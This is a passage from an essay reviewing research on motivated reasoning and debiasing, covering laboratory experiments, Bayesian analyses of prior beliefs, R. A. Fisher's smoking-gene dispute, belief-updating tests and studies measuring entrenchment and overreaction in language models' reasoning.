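The best-known instruction for correcting this is to consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested it in *Considering the opposite* (1984) with two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told people outright to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This fits with Taber and Lodge's finding that students favored their own side despite repeated instructions to be fair.

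Most people think they are already being fair, so an appeal to fairness gives them less to act on than an instruction to consider the opposite. That instruction has since become a standard recommendation. Zenker (2018) lists a version of it, called "devil's advocate", among techniques for legal decisions, along with giving reasons and knowing that a higher court may review the decision.

However, research on the card task suggests that instructions have modest effects. Dawson and colleagues cite several studies in which experimenters told people to try to falsify the rule, and performance usually improved only a little. In one study, the experimenters also gave people grounds for suspicion, such as a hint that the company behind a supposed AIDS drug was disreputable, and about 35 percent chose the right cards. That is below the 46 and 52 percent among students who had a personal reason to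 want the rule to be false, although the experiments differed in other ways.

Yudkowsky asks people to consider the objection that hurts most, which is more demanding than considering the opposite. A religious believer who thinks about the seven days of creation has considered an opposing view, but not the most painful one. Yudkowsky's instruction might work better because it rules out the easy choice, or worse because people have to notice what they are avoiding without an experimenter to point it out. Lord and colleagues did not compare painful objections with ordinary ones, so their success with considering the opposite doesn't show which instruction works better.

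Their remedy also addresses how people judge evidence, but biased judgment does not always produce the dramatic change of belief that made the bias famous. A well-known 1979 experiment seemed to show that people's views become more extreme after they read mixed evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, published in 1996, concluded that this does happen but is uncommon. A remedy may therefore help people judge individual studies more fairly without much changing their final opinions.

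### Evidence left off the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) is a closer laboratory counterpart to Yudkowsky's rule about filtered evidence. It tested whether people allow for missing evidence when they know exactly why it is missing. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average accurately. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and numbers from the other side only when needed to make up a total of three. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could begin.

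In one round, people saw 150 and mostly guessed high. They then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. Anyone who forgot about the missing numbers would average the four on the screen and get 130. The median answer of these 74 people was 120. For another 38 people, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number, and their median answer was 110.

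Over all eight rounds, the first group's estimates were about halfway between the correct answer and the answer that ignores what is missing. But few individuals were consistently halfway. Among participants who stuck to a recognizable method, 87 percent corrected either fully or not at all.

Enke concludes that the missing numbers mostly did not come to mind. The arithmetic was not the main difficulty, since almost 80 percent of people answered correctly when Enke asked them directly for the average of ten draws that were all above 100, or all below it. People also made the error when the computer hid numbers at random, and more often when the visible numbers were awkward to add up.

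He also tried two remedies. One group of 75 first did six practice rounds and learned the true average each time, but this did not reduce the error. Another group of 72 saw an on-screen hint to also "pay attention to those randomly drawn balls that are not shown to you". On a scale where 0 is full correction and 1 is none, the hint cut the average error from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1.

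The hint resembles Yudkowsky's advice to ask what a speaker has left out. It is the closest these experiments come to testing his four rules, though none tested a rule as he wrote it. Enke's participants also had a much easier task than someone reading the news. They saw the hint whenever they made an estimate, and they knew how the computer chose what to show them. A news reader has to remember to ask what was left out, and then guess how an editor or advocate chose what to include.

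No participant had any reason to want the average to be high or low. Filtered evidence can therefore mislead people even when they have no preferred answer, and someone who asks only "Do I want this to be true?" will not catch the mistake.

### Motive or prior belief

Harsh scrutiny of unwelcome claims may not require a motive either. People tend to find the claims they dislike improbable, and a low prior justifies harsh scrutiny. Edwards and Smith (1996), who studied how people evaluate arguments, already called it widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine information.

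Under Bayes' rule, two readers with different prior beliefs can be right to disagree about the quality of the same study. Suppose half of all studies on a gun law are good and reach the right conclusion 90 percent of the time, while the other half are worthless and reach it 50 percent of the time. A new study concludes that the law works. Before reading it, Ann was 80 percent sure that the law works, and Bob thought there was a 20 percent chance. For Ann, a good study had a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of reaching this conclusion, against 0.5 for a worthless one. She should now be 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5), or about 60 percent, confident that the study is good. For Bob, a good study had a probability of only 0.26 of reaching this conclusion, so he should be 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5), or about 34 percent, confident that it is good.

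Bob rates the study much lower than Ann does, though neither has let a wish affect the calculation. Both become more confident that the law works, Ann rising to 90 percent and Bob to 37 percent. An experimenter who collected only their ratings of the study would see what looks like motivated skepticism.

Andrew Little proved a general version of this point in 2025. Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* summarizes the proof. If an experimenter uses something like party membership as a proxy for what people want, and does not know what they believed beforehand, then any beliefs they report could also have come from a reasoner with no motive but different prior beliefs. More participants or better statistics cannot solve this problem. The experimenter has to measure the prior beliefs or control the motive.

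Ditto and colleagues (2019) defended their review of political bias among liberals and conservatives by saying that they had deliberately chosen the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation. But *Bayesian or biased?* lists several common faults in this kind of research. Experimenters often ask about political identity but not about more specific prior beliefs, and they often record what people think of new information without recording what they believe afterwards. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, measured every quantity that Bayes' rule needs and found that people learned political facts as "cautious Bayesians", which implies much milder bias than the ratings suggest.

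One approach is to measure wishes and prior beliefs separately. Herd reports that Celniker and Ditto did this in 2024, when they asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies. People who saw results that clashed with their politics and beliefs rated the methods much lower than people who had not seen the results. Wishes and prior beliefs each had a separate effect. This is evidence for motive, but its strength depends on how well the priors were measured. If someone's true prior is 20 percent but they report 35, some of the effect of their belief will look like an effect of their wishes.

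Assigning the motive at random avoids that difficulty, because people's priors should then be the same on average in every group. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a test must do this, and argues that nobody had yet managed it cleanly. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski tried in a 2026 study of how people judge misinformation. As Herd describes it, they gave people a personality test and then told them falsely that they matched a particular national character, which was chosen at random. This put them on something like "team France". The slight attachment produced a small bias that was very unlikely to be chance. The random payments at Bonn and the random threat of early death are also evidence that stakes affect how people search, whatever they believed before.

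A third approach is to ask a question on which Bayes' rule gives no reason to lean either way. Suppose you name a figure for the crime rate that you think is equally likely to be too high or too low. Someone who may or may not be reliable then tells you that the true rate is higher. Because you thought both answers equally likely, the message alone should not change how much you trust the source. If you trust the source more when it says what you would like to hear, your prior about the crime rate cannot be the reason. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses this approach with numerical questions and reports motivated reasoning on many topics where researchers had suspected it.

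However, wanting something to be true may not be enough to make people believe it more readily. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024), more than 1,500 people judged good and bad news about matters such as cancer survival and infant mortality. They did not trust the good news more, even though nearly everyone would prefer more patients to survive. The estimate was precise enough to make this null result informative. The questions did not involve the participants' self-image or anything they stood to gain, so a definition of motivated credulity that mentions only what a person wants is probably too broad.

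Herd thinks that a good part of the measured bias, but not all of it, comes from motive. He acknowledges that the direct evidence is limited and that his view rests partly on his understanding of how the brain learns from reward. His view seems a fair reading of the studies, which show that motive can matter but not how much of the unequal scrutiny in a political argument it explains.

It is also hard to diagnose a motive in yourself. A common test is to ask whether you would have accepted the same study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Bob would fail this test even though he has done nothing wrong. He gives the study a 34 percent chance of being good, but would have given it 60 percent if it had concluded that the law does not work. Failing the test shows that the conclusion affected your judgment, but not whether the cause was a wish or a reasonable prior.

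Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, instead test for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian who receives the same information in a different order ends up with the same belief. If people judge a ballot proposal differently depending on when they learn which party endorses it, learning about the party may have changed how they wanted to read the rest. This test is hard to run on yourself because once you have read the information in one order, you can't read it for the first time in another.

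Before looking at a study's results, you can write down how likely you think each result is and how good the methods seem, whereas an experimenter has to estimate what you believed beforehand. If your opinion of the methods then falls, you can work out roughly how far an unexpected result should have lowered it. If Bob had begun at 50 percent, like the studies in the example, and ended at 5, his prior would not explain the drop.

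## The rules in real disputes and in records of changing beliefs

Few people write down their beliefs before a dispute begins, so anyone who suspects them of a motive has to judge by what they said and did later. Yudkowsky's example in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who still denied in the late 1950s that anyone had shown that smoking causes lung cancer.

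### Fisher and the smoking gene

Fisher accepted that smokers got lung cancer more often. He suggested that a gene might make some people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to the disease, in which case smoking itself could be harmless. In 1958 he reported in the journal *Nature* that identical twins were more alike in smoking habits than fraternal twins, a sign that genes affect who smokes.

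Fisher also had reasons to prefer this explanation, since he smoked and consulted for tobacco firms. Yudkowsky suggests that the consultancy gave him a hidden motive to find the evidence insufficient. Yudkowsky also says that Fisher testified to Congress, but gives no source, and the claim remains unconfirmed. Fisher did argue his case in print. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) reprints his letters to the *British Medical Journal* and *Nature* along with two lectures.

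In the same year, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as nonsmokers, and the gene is the whole explanation. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry it, p₀ the share of nonsmokers who do, and R the number of times by which it multiplies a person's risk. Then

smokers' risk / nonsmokers' risk = (1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

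However large R is, this ratio cannot exceed p₁/p₀, so the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10 percent of nonsmokers carry it, at least 90 percent of smokers must, and if 12 percent of nonsmokers carry it, the explanation is impossible. Even these figures assume that the gene has an enormous effect on risk. A gene that multiplied the risk by 20 and occurred in 5 percent of nonsmokers would have to occur in 87 percent of smokers. Such a gene would almost determine who smokes, and the resemblance between twins' smoking habits was much too weak for that.

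This made Fisher's hypothesis very implausible but did not rule it out, though Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, calls it a deathblow. In 1971 the Royal College of Physicians rejected the hypothesis chiefly on another ground, that a gene could not explain why deaths from lung cancer had risen so steeply within half a century. Burch (1977), still unconvinced, replied in *The Biology of Cancer* that the recorded rise came at about the same time in men and women, although women took up cigarettes some 30 years later.

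Whether or not Burch had a motive, other researchers could check his claim against the death records. They could also test Fisher's proposal of a gene, and Cornfield's calculation would count against it just as strongly if Fisher had never smoked or taken a fee. A speaker's motive matters more when listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgment, for example about which studies are worth mentioning.

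Yudkowsky presents Fisher as a case of motivated continuation. Stolley, in *When Genius Errs* (1991), criticizes Fisher for being unwilling to examine all the available data and for drawing conclusions prematurely, which sounds more like motivated stopping. Fisher may have done both, since it is easier to call for new evidence if you haven't looked closely at the existing evidence. Stolley thinks Fisher's consultancy and smoking may have influenced him, but does not claim to know. Cornfield and his colleagues agreed that there was more to learn, but wrote that a doctrine of never assessing the evidence until the last piece was in "would be a novel one for science", a line quoted in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*.

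The case is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's warning sign, because he chose it knowing that Fisher was wrong. To know how reliable the sign is, we would also need to count the scientists who had something to gain from delay, asked for more evidence and turned out to be right. We also can't use the sign to tell self-deception from deliberate strategy. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, mentions historians' accounts of how the cigarette industry promoted junk science while trying to discredit scientific thinking in general. An executive who pays to spread doubt and delay regulation may know what the evidence shows.

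### Making a painful question easier to face

Yudkowsky's advice to think about whatever hurts most takes courage to follow, and it doesn't make the thought less painful. In *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008) he added a first step, which is to imagine that the feared claim is true and work out what you would do. Someone who believes in souls, for example, would picture in detail how they would live if there were none. Yudkowsky hopes that this takes less courage than asking how likely the claim is, and that asking becomes easier once you know you could cope with the answer. Fisher might have started by thinking about how he would give up smoking and the consultancy.

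Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills in workshops, argued in a 2016 LessWrong essay that flinching away from a truth often protects a person's reasoning. In her example, a child who wants to be a writer shows her teacher a story. When the teacher points out that "ocean" is misspelled, the child insists that it isn't, bursts into tears and hides in a closet, repeating that she can too be a writer.

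Salamon explains that the child has tied together the questions of whether she misspelled a word and whether she can become a writer. If she admitted the mistake, she would also conclude that she should give up writing, which doesn't follow. Refusing to look at the spelling keeps her from making that bad inference but leaves her with a false belief about a word. The remedy is to separate the questions so that she can accept the correction and keep her ambition.

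Planning a retreat could go wrong here, because the child might practice coping with life as a failed writer, which the spelling mistake gives her no reason to expect. It would be better to ask first what she thinks would follow if the teacher were right, and then whether it really would. A line of retreat is useful for any bad consequences that remain. If Salamon is right, separating the questions should weaken the flinch even if the evidence stays the same, and someone could test this. Both proposals rest on their authors' observations of themselves and other people, so it is unclear how often either one helps.

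### Disagreement about AI risk

Seth Herd studied the brain mechanisms of bias before moving into AI safety research. His *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (May 2026) applies these ideas to the dispute over how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, a question on which well-informed people disagree enormously. Herd compares two analyses from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5 percent, which he later raised to 10. Nate Soares listed three conditions that must all hold for a good outcome and put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent.

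Some of this gap could come from how each list is set up. Someone who gave every item an even chance would get a 1.6 percent risk if disaster requires six steps, and 87.5 percent if success requires three conditions. Herd can make both approaches match his own estimate, but he says this takes deliberate work.

He thinks bias can enter at four stages, when we choose a framing, select evidence, evaluate it and remember it. The people we learn from have their own biases at the same four stages. Because each stage feeds into the next, he multiplies the biases together. Each number in his table is a factor by which bias inflates the odds of the favored view when the evidence fairly supports 50 percent.

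| Kind of thinker | Choosing a framing | Selecting evidence | Evaluating evidence | Remembering evidence | The same four stages in other people, combined | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 58% |
| Careful only in selecting evidence | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.69 | 69% |
| Typical | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 3.08 | 86% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.08 | 97% |

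Before calculating the last column, Herd reduces each total because biases do not always push in the same direction. For the typical thinker, the total falls from 9.0 to 6.6. Two typical thinkers with opposite preferences could therefore start from the same balanced evidence and end up at 86 percent and 14 percent.

Herd says that several of these inputs are guesses. He calls the framing factors a "pure wild guess" and assumes that other people's biases are about as large as our own. Even the numbers based on experiments need assumptions to fit this model. The factor of 1.9 for selecting evidence comes from studies in which people strongly preferred to read material that agreed with them, but how much that preference distorts belief depends on how strong each piece of evidence is. When someone reads four articles for their view and two against, the two extra articles inflate the odds by a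 factor of 1.44 if each article should change them by a factor of 1.2, and by a factor of 9 if each should change them by a factor of 3.

The final percentages depend heavily on this stage. An expert who already knows all the main arguments may have little evidence left to select. Without the two selection factors, the typical thinker ends up at about 66 percent. Herd invites readers to substitute their own numbers but stands by his claim that biases compound. That claim is plausible, but he knows of no study that measures the combined effect.

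He also suspects that motivated stopping is a major factor in thinking about complex subjects. But the earlier coin example showed that stopping early does not by itself make a perfect reasoner overconfident on average. A memory effect that Herd mentions could cause overconfidence. After we put a subject aside, we remember the conclusion better than the reasoning behind it, so we may forget how weak the case was or how much we left unchecked.

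His remedies mostly address feelings. He tries to notice when he is reluctant to engage with an argument, and often traces the reluctance to his feelings about the people making it or to how he would feel if he had to change his mind. He would like to extend *Leave a Line of Retreat* to public debate by helping people feel safe changing their minds. He therefore thinks politeness helps people reason, since an irritated opponent has one more motive to reject what you say.

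One commenter objected that people are too quick to dismiss the possibility of justified confidence. Someone who deeply understands the arguments on every side and can see where some of them fail may reasonably be confident even though other experts disagree. The commenter agreed that this is rare and that most people who think they are in this position are wrong, but argued that suspicion of them should be limited enough for good arguments to overcome it. Herd largely agreed. Without that limit, "you are probably biased" would become another Fully General Counterargument.

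Forecasters can compare their probabilities with what happens to check whether their confidence was justified. Nobody can do this yet for the largest questions about AI, because the events haven't happened.

### Checking a record of beliefs

Conservation of expected evidence makes it possible to test how people update without knowing the outcome or what evidence they saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built such a test for records of someone's changing probability for an event. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For a Bayesian, movement must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty.

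Suppose you toss two fair coins and want to know whether both will land heads. Your probability starts at 25 percent, so your uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, you drop to 0 and stay there, for a movement of (1/4)² = 1/16. If it lands heads, you rise to 50 percent and then go to either 0 or 100 percent, for a total of (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 3/16.

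The equality holds because, for a change from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). A Bayesian expects q to equal p on average, so the expected difference is zero. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming surer shows too much movement, which is a sign that they overreact to news or neglect what they knew before. If they become very sure with little movement, they may be underreacting or favoring what they already believe.

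Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than their growing certainty justified. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In Betfair's sports betting markets, beliefs moved about as much as the fall in uncertainty justified, after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

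On average, then, these forecasters were not too stubborn, though the experiments on political arguments might lead one to expect that they would be. But they were forecasting events, not defending political positions, and the test is poor at detecting some forms of wishful thinking. Suppose someone always begins at 50 percent and talks themselves up to 75. The movement is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, which is also a change of 0.0625. Because the two amounts are equal, this person passes the test despite violating the theorem every time. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift toward one particular answer.

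### Measuring entrenchment in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the theorem to language models, the AI systems that produce text in chatbots. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, as a Bayesian's probability does. They recorded a model's belief near the start of its reasoning and again later, then fitted a straight line across many questions:

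change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the gap between a belief that starts at 80 percent and one that starts at 20 percent widens by 6 percentage points on average.

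The six models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, all since superseded by newer models. They forecast events that took place after their training data ended, assessed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and judged from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a conference should accept it. A separate model read their reasoning and rated how strongly each step expressed a belief.

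When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction had a positive score. Some instructions asked the model to challenge its first view and others asked it to stick to that view. Averaging the published step-by-step scores over the six models gives:

| Task | No instruction | Told to think critically | Told to stick to first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
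| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Paper review | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Telling a model to think critically reduced entrenchment somewhat in forecasting and made almost no difference elsewhere. Telling people to be fair has a similarly weak effect. The zero in the last column is odd, because three models had negative scores after being told to hold on to their first view. Either the instruction had an unexpected effect or the score does not measure entrenchment well on this task.

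In another setup, two copies of a model argued opposite sides. None of the 18 forecasting scores from these debates differed significantly from zero, which fits Yudkowsky's view that two clever arguers can accomplish much of what an honest investigator would. In paper review, however, many of the debates still produced clear entrenchment.

A model could also get a positive score without being stubborn, if its first guesses were too close to 50 percent and its answers improved as it moved further away. He and his colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions, as measured by the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. With a score of around 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were less accurate by this measure than answering 50 percent every time. But this correlation does not prove that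 entrenchment caused the errors, and they found no such link for paper review.

Reading beliefs from text also introduces error. If the judge rates the starting belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, so the model will seem to have backed away from its view. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that these random errors push the Martingale Score below zero and make Augenblick and Rabin's measure overstate movement. A simulated, perfectly rational reasoner scored −0.035 before they corrected for the errors and 0.002 afterwards. The positive scores He and colleagues found may therefore understate the entrenchment.

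With both tests corrected, Akke and colleagues found the opposite problem in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, the models chose chemistry or biology experiments and then saw the results. All five overreacted to new data, whether the instructions gave the real chemical names or disguised the problem completely. Their beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones.

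The earlier models had mostly been thinking without new evidence, while the newer ones received fresh results in every round. A model may therefore entrench itself in one setting and overreact in another. The newer models also searched badly, choosing experiments close to ones they had already seen even though they mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their written reasoning. Telling them explicitly to explore made no difference. Their choices became more exploratory when the researchers gave them a statistical tool and hid the list of past results.

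Other tests still find that models favor existing beliefs. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models logical problems in which new information could overturn an earlier conclusion, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for a judge by reading the probabilities of multiple-choice answers directly from two small models. Each model answered the same question repeatedly and could see its earlier answers. Those answers were its own guesses and added no information about the question, so its probabilities should not have shifted systematically. They drifted over roughly the first five answers, then stabilized. Training the models to be consistent greatly reduced the drift but did not always make their probabilities more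 accurate. A model that kept assigning 90 percent to a false answer would pass both this test and Augenblick and Rabin's.
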